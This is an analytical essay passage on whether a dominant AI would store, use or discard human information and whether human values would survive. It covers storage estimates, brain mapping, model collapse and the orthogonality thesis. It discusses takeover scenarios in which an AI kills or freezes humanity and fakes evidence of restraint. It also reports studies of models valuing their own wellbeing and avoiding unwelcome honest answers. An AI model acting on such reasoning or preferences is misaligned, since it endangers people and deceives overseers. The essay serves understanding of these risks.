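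Digital records still leave out most of what people say and do. Turchin estimates that a brain puts out at most about a kilobyte a second through speech and movement, or 2 terabytes in 70 years. For 8 billion people that is 16 zettabytes, which happens to equal the estimate for all the world's storage. The longest diary he knows of, whose writer made an entry every five minutes for decades, is 180 megabytes, less than a ten-thousandth of a lifetime's output.

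Much of the rest exists only in living people, as memories they have never told anyone, manual skills, and languages nobody has written down. Nearly all such information from earlier generations is already lost.

### Genomes and brains

A human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it takes 2 bits, and the whole genome takes about 0.75 gigabytes. For 8 billion people that comes to 6 exabytes, or twice as much if the archive keeps the copies inherited from both parents. But people's genomes are nearly identical, so an archive could store one in full and, for everyone else, only the places where they differ from it. If each person has 5 million differences and each difference takes 5 bytes, the archive needs 25 megabytes per person, or 0.2 exabytes for humanity.

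Laboratories have sequenced only a small fraction of living people, so most genomes exist only in human cells. Some genomes of the dead may be recoverable. Turchin expects future archaeologists to find DNA in graves, furniture, paper and soil. Descendants' DNA also helps, because each child carries half of a parent's genome, and three children together carry seven eighths on average. The genomes of people who left neither remains nor descendants are mostly gone.

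Brains hold far more. In 2024, Shapson-Coe and colleagues published images of 1.05 cubic millimetres of human cortex, detailed enough to show synapses, the junctions through which neurons send signals. The sample produced 1.4 petabytes of data. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives the volume of a whole brain as 1.3 million cubic millimetres. If every part of the brain needs as much data per cubic millimetre as this sample did, images of one brain would take up about 1.7 zettabytes, or a tenth of the world's storage.

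Other estimates differ mainly because they assume a different level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues get 2 to 2.8 zettabytes by dividing the brain into cubes 10 nanometres wide and storing 2 bytes for each. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gets 0.2 zettabytes by using cubes 18 nanometres wide and storing 1 byte for each. The larger cubes have nearly six times the volume and each takes half the storage, which explains the gap. Compression could shrink the images a lot, since one recent method reduces such data by a factor of 128 and still lets software trace the neurons.

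A list of the connections between neurons takes much less space than the images they are traced from. Nowinski (2024) calculates the size of such a list for a whole human brain in *On human nanoscale synaptome*. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 5 bytes, and identifying one of its terminals takes 2 more. A synapse joins two neurons, so recording it takes 14 bytes. If each synapse is listed only once, the whole brain needs 0.6 petabytes at 1,000 synapses per neuron, or 6 petabytes at 10,000.

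This map is at least 280,000 times smaller than the uncompressed images, but it records only which neurons connect. Adding the position and size of every synapse roughly triples the total. The larger map still leaves out much of the chemistry that determines how strongly one neuron affects another, and nobody knows how much of a person's memory depends on those details.

At the 2023 price of about $11 a terabyte, which *Comparative prospects* also gives, the disks would cost:

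| Information | Per item or person | Total for 8 billion people | Cost of disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of 100 million books | 0.5 megabytes | 50 terabytes | $550 |
| Genomes, differences only | 25 megabytes | 0.2 exabytes | $2 million |
| Genomes in full | 0.75 gigabytes | 6 exabytes | $66 million |
| Speech and movement over 70 years | 2 terabytes | 16 zettabytes | $180 billion |
| Lists of brain connections | 0.6 to 6 petabytes | 4,800 to 48,000 zettabytes | $53 trillion to $530 trillion |
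| Uncompressed brain images | 1.7 zettabytes | 14 billion zettabytes | About $10²⁰ |

The total for books does not depend on the number of people. Brain connections probably can't be reduced to a list of differences, as genomes can, because human brains don't share a neuron-by-neuron plan.

Storing the connections in everyone's brains is beyond any government today but would be easy for an AI that controlled the solar system. If a 20-terabyte disk weighs 0.7 kilograms, the larger total would need about 1.7 billion tons of disks, roughly the mass of an asteroid a little over a kilometre across. Getting the information out of people's heads would be much harder than storing it.

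### What language models have absorbed

AI has already absorbed a large share of public text, but most of the original words can't be recovered from the models. Training adjusts a language model's parameters, or weights, to make it better at predicting the next piece of a text. One version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. At four characters a token, that is about 60 terabytes of text.

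In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much data a model can hold. They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them, and each contains exactly 704 bits of information. The researchers measured the amount stored by calculating how many fewer bits were needed to describe the data when the model was available. As they added more sequences, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the limit only from about 3.5 to 3.8.

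Other experiments give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for models trained on random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, from models that learned made-up facts. All of these figures are closer to lower bounds than to hard limits, because training doesn't always find the most efficient way to store information.

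At 3.6 bits per parameter, the Llama model could hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about one part in 17,000 of its training text. That is one bit for every 520 tokens, or roughly a page. Even if compression first cut the text to a tenth of its size, the model could hold only one part in 1,700 of the result. This assumes that the 3.6-bit figure, which comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, still applies at 8 billion, but the text exceeds the model's capacity by so much that a moderate error would hardly matter.

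At the same rate, a model would need about 130 trillion parameters to store all 60 terabytes word for word. This would waste space, since Morris and colleagues' models used 16 bits of storage to hold every 3.6 bits of information. An AI that needed the exact words would do better to keep the files and look things up. Separate facts take less room than full texts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model with a trillion parameters could memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, after 100 passes through it.

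Models trained on real text memorised individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity, then relied more on patterns that many passages share. Morris and colleagues tested this by giving models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checking whether they continued it word for word. Models trained on very little text always did. Models trained on a lot of text did so about as often with passages they had never seen as with passages from their training data, so the continuations they got right must have been predictable.

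The researchers had removed duplicates from the text, so their result is less informative about famous passages. Well-known poems, laws and software licences appear thousands of times on the internet, and models are much more likely to memorise them word for word. A model would retain hardly anything of a diary that appeared online once. Morris and colleagues also predict that when a model has 100 or more tokens of training data per parameter, a standard test of whether a given passage was in that data will do no better than guessing. The Llama model had nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

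### An archive, a predictive model and a running copy

Suppose a woman dies and leaves a long diary. An archive keeps her exact words. A language model trained on the diary can produce new entries in her style, with opinions much like hers. A running copy of her brain, if anyone could make one, would go through the same internal processes that produced the diary.

The three differ most on subjects the diary doesn't cover. If somebody asks about a childhood holiday she never wrote about, the archive contains no answer. The language model would probably invent a plausible holiday. The running copy would either remember the real one or say it had forgotten.

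Zanichelli and colleagues, who use a similar example, call the language model a simulation and the running copy an emulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any method, whereas an emulation matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causes and effects at some chosen level of detail. They explain that a diary contains far too little information to determine its writer's brain, so training on the diary alone cannot turn a simulation into an emulation.

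Researchers don't agree on how much detail an emulation needs. It might be enough to copy every neuron and its connections, or the copy might also need to include hormones, the supporting cells around neurons, and the states of individual molecules. If the finer details matter, the lists of connections in the table contain too little information to preserve a person. Even if an emulation were perfect, it would still be unclear whether it was conscious or the same person as the original.

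An AI could hold every book and message ever written, and imitate any author well enough to fool the author's friends, without containing any memories that people hadn't recorded.

### How far brain mapping has come

Zanichelli and colleagues describe the state of the field in September 2025. Researchers had complete wiring maps only for very small nervous systems.

| Animal | Neurons | Progress by September 2025 |
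|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete maps of adult brains |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about 0.00007 percent of the brain |

Researchers make such a map by treating a dead brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photographing each slice with an electron microscope. Software then follows every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. In the human sample, software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Experts needed more than three and a half hours to correct each neuron, and the first release contained only 104 corrected cells.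 At that speed, correcting a whole human brain would take about 150 million years of full-time work.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* extrapolates from mouse research that mapping one human brain would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion. Most of that would pay people to correct errors in the map, a job AI could take over. Newer software already makes at most a tenth as many errors of some important kinds, and the cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first roundworm map to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. But neurons in mammals are larger and harder to trace.

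Imaging would still take a long time. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that 20 of the fastest electron microscopes would need four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain is about 2,600 times as large, so 10,000 such microscopes would need about 21 years to image one. To image the brains of all 8 billion living people within a century, an AI would need about 17 trillion microscopes, unless it invented a much faster method. But preserved tissue keeps its structure, so an AI could preserve everyone's brains first and image them over thousands of years.

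Copying a living person's brain with present methods would kill them. An AI that copied everyone's brain this way would hold far more human information than any library, but no living humans would remain unless it spared some people or later ran the copies.

A wiring map also doesn't show how the brain behaves when it is active, and nobody can yet work that out from structure alone. To learn how structure relates to activity, researchers want to record every neuron in a living animal and then map the same animal's brain. No one has recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, even in the roundworm. Zanichelli and colleagues think physical barriers rule this out in humans with current or near-future technology. They would rather learn the rules linking structure to activity in small animals and apply them to maps of larger brains.

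Computers can already simulate as many neurons as a human brain has. Lu and colleagues built a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which ran on about 14,000 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. After they tuned it to data from brain scans, its activity correlated fairly well with the activity in those scans. But the scans divide the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide, each holding nearly 2 million neurons on average, and the team chose the individual connections at random, so the simulation contains no one's memories.

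### Rebuilding people from traces

Turchin hopes that a future superintelligence could recreate people who left no preserved brain. Turchin and Chernyakov list this as one of several ways to bring back the dead in *Classification of Approaches to Technological Resurrection*. Another is cryonics, the freezing of bodies or brains for later revival. They acknowledge that none of these methods works today.

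Turchin treats a mind as an unknown mathematical function and a person's behaviour as its output. Anyone who sees the numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 can guess that the function squares its input, because the rule is much simpler than the list. A brain, however, contains far more information than the behaviour it produces. Turchin estimates that describing its 100 trillion synapses takes about 10¹⁶ bytes, which is 5,000 times the 2 × 10¹² bytes needed for a perfect recording of a lifetime of speech and movement. He concludes that this probably rules out recovering the full wiring from behaviour.

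He then argues that a good copy needs much less. People lose neurons all their lives and forget most of each day, yet they remain the same people, so he proposes to accept a copy if it differs from the original by no more than the person would change in a year. He puts conscious memory at about 1 gigabyte, and thinks that 10 megabytes might capture most of what is distinctive and important about somebody. At 10 megabytes each, all living people would take up 80 petabytes.

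The 10-megabyte estimate is the weakest part of the argument. It is suspiciously close to Turchin's estimate of roughly the most a person could write about themselves in 100 days. No experiment shows that a self-description of this length is enough to reconstruct someone to within the amount a person changes in a year. A skilled imitation might satisfy the person's friends, but they can check only what they know about the person.

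Some traces also identify a person without revealing much about them. A bank can recognise a customer's signature, but nobody can work out from it how the customer's brain controls the pen. An AI could use such a trace to reject a wrong reconstruction of a person, but it would first need a way to produce reconstructions to test.

In *You Only Live Twice*, Turchin suggests that the AI could recreate people from the past by simulating history. It would start from their DNA and the conditions they grew up in, run their lives forward, and adjust the simulation until it matched the surviving records. The simulated Homer, for instance, would have to compose the *Iliad*. Turchin thinks it would be more efficient to simulate all of humanity together than one person at a time, because a single fact can be evidence about many minds. If a town had a tower, everyone who lived there knew about it, and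 somebody must have built it. When a simulated person died, the AI would save the state of their mind and later revive them in a more pleasant simulation.

He concedes that the records will never answer every question about the past. We may never learn whether Tsar Alexander I joined the plot to kill his father, and most private thoughts left no trace. Many different pasts fit the same evidence. If only 100 independent yes-or-no facts about somebody are missing, about 10³⁰ versions of that person are consistent with everything we know. The AI could create one of them, but it couldn't tell whether it was the right one.

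Turchin's answer relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. The AI would use a quantum process to fill each gap at random, so different branches of the universe would get different versions, and one of them would be right. He illustrates the difficulty with a man called Bob, who wants to bring back his friend John Smith but remembers only that the surname began with S. If a machine adds four random letters, it produces "Smith" in about one branch in 457,000. Some branch would therefore contain the right John, but Bob would almost certainly meet someone else.

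The AI could improve its odds by choosing only from real surnames, and Turchin proposes similar restrictions for minds. A commenter he quotes objects that the parts of a mind, unlike the letters in a random name, don't vary independently, because they all come from one life. Someone assembled from random parts might remember a childhood that doesn't fit their personality, or have skills they never practised. To avoid this, the AI would have to simulate a whole life for each version it considered, including all the unhappy lives.

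## Whether AI would keep human information or discard it

An AI in control of the solar system would need almost none of its resources to store human information. Turchin expects a few milligrams of advanced computing material to hold exabytes of data. At one exabyte per milligram, storing a list of the connections in everyone's brains would take at most 48 kilograms of material. Keeping people alive would take far more. Turchin estimates that a space base for even a small group might weigh several thousand tons.

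An AI with goals unrelated to humans might therefore keep the records and let the people die. It would have a reason to keep people alive only if they gave it something that records couldn't.

### Reasons to keep it

The simplest reason for an AI to keep human information is that it may need it. A young AI might need to know how an old power plant behaves in a cold winter, and perhaps only the plant's technicians know. Turchin argues more broadly that every person has unique information, which an AI could save with few resources but might never be able to reconstruct. The AI can't tell in advance which facts will matter to its survival, so he thinks it should keep them all. It could store human DNA and history for billions of years without using them, then bring people back if it found a use for people. Tomasik likewise thinks that a rogue AI might take samples and save specimens before it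 destroyed life on Earth.

Human history might also help an AI predict what it will meet in space. Other species may have evolved elsewhere and built their own AIs, and humanity is the only known example of how that happens. Turchin expects an AI to simulate the human past for this reason. The simulations would be useful even to an AI that only wanted to make gold atoms, because a hostile alien AI could stop it.

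Human records also show where the AI's goals came from. If it worried that its successors were drifting from those goals, it might want to study its training data and the decisions of the engineers who built it.

An AI might also keep human information to use in trade. Turchin suggests that it could offer records of humans to alien AIs, and the essay *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* describes unique data about human biology and culture as a possible currency.

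An AI would also have reasons to delete some human information. Notes on its weaknesses could help a rival, and if it wanted strangers to think it had treated its creators well, it would have reason to destroy evidence that it hadn't. But these reasons don't apply to most of what people have recorded, such as nineteenth-century cookbooks, which an AI would gain almost nothing by deleting.

### The argument that records aren't enough

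Some writers argue that an AI with the goal of learning would have to keep humanity alive. *AI Needs Us?* bases this argument on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s, but the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin flips is usually about as long as the list of results. If a human life is like the coin flips, no exact model of it can be much simpler than the life.

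The essay adds that tiny causes can have large effects. It cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculation about billiard balls. To predict the ninth collision, you have to allow for the gravity of a person standing beside the table. By the 56th, you have to allow for every particle in the universe. If human society is similarly unpredictable, an AI could only learn what people will do by watching them.

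*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* reaches the same conclusion from the idea that learning is compression. An AI learns by finding patterns that let it describe the world more briefly. A simulation only works out the consequences of patterns the AI already has, whereas the outside world might contain new ones. Humanity is the richest known source of such patterns, so the AI should preserve it and interfere as little as possible to avoid contaminating the data. Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have reason to do this, because it might one day have to fight an AI whose only goal was to make screwdrivers, and something it had learned from humans could help it win.

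These two arguments don't fit together well. If a life is as patternless as a series of coin flips, watching it teaches the AI only what one person happened to do, but if human lives contain patterns, the AI can learn them and then needs people less. Kolmogorov complexity limits only how far the AI can compress a record, and the AI could store the record uncompressed. The claim that simulation teaches nothing new is also too strong. The essay's example is chess programs that play themselves, but DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in 2017 by playing itself, without studying any human games.

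An AI wouldn't necessarily find people worth watching just because it couldn't predict them. One commenter on *AI Needs Us?* points out that further digits of pi can't be known without computing them either, so by the same reasoning the AI would build ever larger computers to find more digits. Another accepts that an AI would need some real people to check that its simulations were accurate, but expects it to stop needing them once the simulations were good enough.

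### Whether humans are the best source

Soares and Yudkowsky make a more general objection in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*. They imagine an AI that loves symmetry. It could rearrange our atoms into far more symmetrical objects instead of protecting us for our roughly symmetrical bodies and the wheels we make. Even if it only liked symmetrical humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the clones using as few resources as possible. Farmers who wanted eggs treated chickens in much this way, breeding hens that laid faster and keeping them in terrible conditions.

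They think the same applies to an AI that values truth, which they describe as part of the plan at Elon Musk's company xAI. The AI could find more truths by using our matter for something else. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they add that a superintelligence might learn about the world without feeling curious, just as chess programs win without feeling determined. If it did feel curious, it could build minds that it found more interesting than ours.

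This argument is persuasive about truths in general, but less so about history. An AI that has destroyed every trace of its own engineers can't find out what they were thinking, however it arranges atoms. For questions about Earth's past, humans and their records may be the only source. The AI would still have to decide how much of this information was worth having.

Suppose it wants to estimate how willing a typical evolved species is to cooperate with strangers, on a scale from 0 to 100. Individual humans typically differ from the human average by 20 points, and species typically differ from one another by 10. If the AI bases its estimate on n humans chosen at random, the typical error is

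√(10² + 20²/n)

The error is about 22.4 points if the AI studies one person and 10.2 if it studies a hundred. Studying the other 8 billion people would reduce it by only another 0.2, because the remaining error comes from studying only one species. The AI would learn more from a second species, or perhaps from creatures it had bred itself.

*AI Needs Us?*, which argues for keeping people, points out that rare cases are an exception. If one person in a billion has some revealing trait, a sample of a million people has a 0.1 percent chance of including anyone with it, whereas the whole population includes about eight. But once the AI has studied everyone alive, it would wait nearly eight years on average for the next case, at about 130 million births a year.

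### When a copy can replace a person

Today, an AI that wanted people's unrecorded memories and skills would have to keep those people alive, at least until it had learned what they knew. It would also have a reason to invent a good brain scanner, and its reason to keep people alive would weaken as the scanner improved.

The more completely an AI can copy what people know, the less reason it has to keep them alive for their information. Suppose what somebody knows is worth 100 units to the AI, and keeping that person alive takes 1 unit a year. If the AI can't copy that knowledge, it keeps the person alive. Once it can make a complete copy for 5 units, the living person is worth keeping only if each further year of experience is worth more than 1 unit.

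An AI might kill people before it could scan their brains, if it could freeze them instead. Turchin recommends that an AI that has to kill humanity do so reversibly, by freezing or scanning people's brains, and as late as possible. He means this as a last resort, but it undermines his argument that an AI should spare people because it can't undo killing them. An AI that was confident it could revive people from frozen brains would have less reason to spare them.

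A cautious AI might still keep some people alive to check that its copies behaved like the originals, but a few thousand would probably be enough.

### Whether a copy counts as survival

Suppose an AI scans all 8 billion people by a method that kills them, then runs the copies as software. Somebody who thinks survival requires a living body would count 8 billion deaths, while somebody who thinks a person is a pattern of information might count none.

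In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts uploading people without their consent as killing them, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. If everyone were uploaded without consent and 40 percent would be fine with it, the death toll would be 4.8 billion. How the AI treats the copies also matters, because people might reject being uploaded on account of that treatment. His definition covers brains that the AI emulates, so a file that nobody ever runs wouldn't obviously qualify as survival.

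Soares and Yudkowsky expect a superintelligence to kill us, though they can't rule out that it would keep records. The most plausible way they know of for humans to live on is for the AI to meet aliens who buy a copy of the record of Earth and run digital humans for their own purposes. Even then, it would be debatable whether everyone had died, and Soares and Yudkowsky don't consider this a happy ending.

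A sale would also make survivors hard to count. If three buyers each run the same woman's record, one a billion years from now and another after editing her memories, it is unclear whether she has survived once, three times or not at all.

It is also unclear how much an AI could earn this way. The first buyer could resell the record, so the AI might get a good price only once. Buyers would have to check that the AI hadn't made up the species. And a buyer who wanted only information would have no reason to pay extra for living people, so the prospect of a sale gives an AI much more reason to keep records than to keep humans alive.

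Reputation is a better reason to keep people alive. *why asi might preserve its progenitors* suggests that alien AIs might judge a new AI by how it had treated its creators, and that a thriving humanity would be evidence of restraint. An AI that considers only the effects of its actions would spare people if it expected this to win allies or prevent an attack. An AI would have a further reason to spare them if it believed similar AIs elsewhere would make the same choice, and it preferred a universe where AIs don't destroy weaker beings.

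The essay raises several problems with this idea. Sparing humans might take so few resources that it proves little, like a small donation from a billionaire. Alien AIs might not care about humans any more than people once cared about honey bees. Or the AI might alter people's brains so that they always looked happy, or kill them and fabricate the evidence. Deception seems the most serious problem, because distant observers would see only what the AI chose to send them. The essay predicts a temporary reprieve at best.

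### One archive or many

One dominant AI could bring together related records, such as a letter from one archive, the reply from another, and what both writers' grandchildren remembered. It could also protect the collection from accidents by keeping copies in different places. If it kept ten copies, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being destroyed in a given century, the chance of losing all ten that century would be 1 in 10²⁰.

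But the same AI would control all ten. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each century that it decides to delete the archive, or that a faulty update corrupts every copy. The archive is then more likely than not to be gone after 6,900 years, no matter how many copies there are.

If many AIs shared power, no single decision could erase everything, but each AI would keep only what was useful to it. Suppose 20 of them have copies of the same old family letters, and each has a 50 percent chance of deleting its copy in any century. The chance that all 20 delete theirs in the first century is less than one in a million. But the chance that any copy survives a thousand years is only about 2 percent, unless somebody makes new ones. The single archive would have a 90 percent chance of lasting that long.

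These numbers are only illustrative, and more careful AIs would do much better. But the example also overstates the benefit of having many AIs, because it treats the deletions as independent. If the letters are useless to one AI, they are probably useless to the others. Physics textbooks would survive in either scenario, but family letters might depend on people who still had their own libraries and servers.

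Rivalry between AIs would cause further losses. An AI with valuable medical records would have reason to keep them from its competitors, and if it lost a war, the only copy could be destroyed. Each AI might also store information in a format that only its own software could read. A dominant AI would also have to convert old files, but it would have no rivals to hide them from.

### AI trained on the output of AI

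Even if every file survives, the AIs in use might gradually reflect less of what people wrote. Researchers call this model collapse, a decline in variety or quality that can happen when developers train each generation of a model on the output of earlier ones.

Suppose one sentence in 1,000 contains some unusual word. A model learns from 1,000 human sentences chosen at random and then writes 1,000 more, from which the next model learns. The word has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in the human sentences. If it doesn't appear, the model never learns it, and neither do its successors. A word that appears in one sentence in ten is practically certain to be passed on.

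*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a similar result for a model that draws numbers from a bell curve. If each generation fits a new curve to numbers drawn from the previous generation's curve, the spread eventually shrinks to zero. With 100 numbers per generation and the standard method of fitting, the average variance falls by 1 percent each time, so it halves in 69 generations.

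*Technohybridism* (2026) recounts that Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that training generative models indiscriminately on AI output made the rare parts of the original data disappear. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), the decline typically appears within a few generations if developers don't add enough fresh human data.

The effect of training on AI output depends greatly on whether that output replaces human data or adds to it. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports proofs that complete replacement makes the loss of variety inevitable, however large the model. It also reports other work in which training stayed stable because developers kept the original data and added to it. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which mixing real and synthetic data didn't prevent collapse.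 Part of the disagreement may come from definitions, since some researchers measure how badly a model predicts the original data and others measure how much variety it loses. Small languages might suffer first because so little text exists in them.

These results support part of the case for preserving complexity. Data from outside a model can be worth more than data the model generates, so an AI has a reason to keep original human data. But the successful countermeasures reuse old human data, which the AI could store without keeping any humans alive.

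A dominant AI could always go back to its archive of human text. AIs that bought text from one another, without knowing how much of it was machine-written, would be more at risk of losing human information. People can also spread AI language without anybody retraining a model. *Technohybridism* describes a social loop in which people and institutions choose which machine-written phrases to keep and repeat, and their choices gradually change how a community writes.

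Many AIs would also preserve less variety if their outputs were much the same. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored the similarity of pairs of answers on a scale where identical answers score 1 and random pairs from the whole collection score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found a similar effect across 23 models and 13 languages.

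Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are a poor comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent of the pairs also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But neither team gave people the same requests, so we don't know how much more repetitive the models are than humans.

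The two teams also disagree about metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups of answers, which compared time to a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors from 15 newer models and found rivers in 80.5 percent of them and weavers in only 13.6 percent. There were also many less common comparisons, such as time as a shadow (just under 1 percent).

Those less common answers show that similar output doesn't mean the information is gone. A model can contain many metaphors and still usually produce the river, and Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers just by changing the prompt. The danger comes when the next generation is trained on the models' answers, because a small sample could easily miss a comparison as rare as the shadow. If the models also have similar tendencies, they might all lose the same information, and 20 AIs would preserve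 much less than 20 independent archives.

### How likely one AI is to absorb it all

One AI could absorb all human information only if several things happened:

1. One AI becomes dominant.
2. The information still exists at that point.
3. The AI is able to extract it.
4. The AI wants it enough to do so.
5. The AI doesn't lose or delete it later.

If each step had an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole chain would have about a 33 percent chance. At 50 percent each, it would have about a 3 percent chance. Nobody has the data to choose between such numbers. The steps also affect one another, because an AI that wins quickly and without much violence probably leaves more archives intact and can build better scanners. A long war would make every later step less likely.

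For published text, the middle three steps are nearly certain, since AI companies have already collected so much of it. Whether one AI ends up with the only copy depends mainly on whether one becomes dominant. If there are many AIs, several would probably have most of the same text. The steps are less certain for private digital records, because war or deletion might destroy the records before one AI controlled the servers, and strong encryption might keep some unreadable.

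An AI absorbing everyone's memories is much less likely than one AI becoming dominant. Absorbing them would require a scanner that nobody knows how to build, and people would have to live until it existed. About 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year wait would lose the memories of some 600 million even if the AI harmed nobody. The AI would also need a reason to scan billions of people. A small sample might answer most of its questions, so if it scanned anyone, it would probably scan only a sample.

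## Whether human values survive with the information

An AI that absorbed every human record would know a great deal about what people value, but it might not value the same things. A historian can explain why the Aztecs sacrificed prisoners without wanting to sacrifice anyone, and an AI could similarly understand human ethics without adopting it.

### Intelligence and goals

The main reason to expect such detachment is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A superintelligence could therefore spend its whole existence counting the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, an intelligent mind that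 urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states it modestly, as the claim that making an AI very capable doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

Bostrom draws support from the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* contrasts this with a view it attributes to followers of Immanuel Kant. On this view, some things really are worth wanting, so rational beings' desires should change as they learn more and eventually converge.

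Suppose an AI can predict perfectly how any person would judge any act. It wants to make as many batteries as possible, and it plans to poison an inhabited valley to get the lithium underneath. It correctly predicts that nearly everyone would call this wrong, and uses that prediction to decide whom to hide the plan from. On Hume's view, its reasoning contains no mistake, because its beliefs are true and its plan serves its desire.

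A Kantian could reply that the AI has learned only what people judge to be wrong, not why it is wrong. An atheist can learn to predict which foods a rabbi will forbid and still see no reason to avoid them. On this view, if the AI understood the real reasons against poisoning people, it would change its plan.

Bostrom answers that an AI could be superb at planning and still lack whatever ability this understanding requires. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. He may be irrational, but he could be very good at scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays. So even if the Kantian is right about reason, the AI might still poison the valley.

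Even an AI that discovered moral truths might not side with humans. *Against Coercion* (2026) gives humans and AI only "a decent chance" of agreeing if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, because it is unclear what those truths are and how anyone would find them. The Oxford essay suggests that a superintelligence designed to be friendly might discover a higher purpose to which humans are irrelevant, and reluctantly set them aside.

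Other critics think it is unrealistic to separate intelligence from values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the two evolved together in living things, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This might be a good reason to expect some combinations of intelligence and goals more than others. But an AI whose values served its own survival and growth could be a dangerous competitor to humans.

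*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) claims that language models are already evidence against the thesis. In the 13,058 moments it analyzed from 783 works of science fiction, the most common reason for a machine's bad decision was misinterpreted instructions. Modern models mostly agree with people about such cases, so the paper concludes that general intelligence naturally brings common sense. But the battery-making AI fully understands what people want and ignores it.

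### What models come to prefer

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They checked whether each model's choices fitted a single ranking. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent ranking of the three. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 percent. The rankings of larger models also resembled one another more closely.

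Some of the rankings were disturbing. The researchers estimated how much GPT-4o valued N lives in a given country with the equation

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

where a and b are constants for that country. Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same value as ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. That is roughly the exchange rate they found. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More reassuringly, more capable models tended to be more strongly opposed to gaining power by force.

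These were answers to hypothetical questions. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model could choose between a task and a longer version with twice as many items. The models tended to choose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. This tendency was stronger in more capable models.

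In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. The penalty was 310 Elo points, meaning a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 percent of the time. They also avoided ethical judgements. Their favourites were questions that called for the kind of text they wrote when they could write anything.

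Wang and colleagues doubt that training objectives explain all of these preferences, because developers often reward models for doing tedious work. Some of the preferences are recognisably human, since people also dislike boring jobs and awkward conversations. But nobody would choose to give an AI that governed them a dislike of telling people unwelcome truths.

All such measurements depend on the method. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown and loss of memory, in five formats. Only 12.4 percent of the variation that distinguished one model from another would carry over to a new format. Hung estimates that a reliable ranking would require about 38 formats. This was a short project by one researcher, and three of the models gave too few usable answers to include in the main analysis. Still, the effect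 of format may help explain why published results conflict. Hung notes that Mikaelson and colleagues found coherent preferences in only 10.4 percent of the cases they tested.

Hung didn't test the method that Wang's team used, in which models have to carry out their choices. The team's broadest findings, which held across nearly all 20 models, are probably more reliable than a precise exchange rate between lives.

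### Understanding instructions and breaking them

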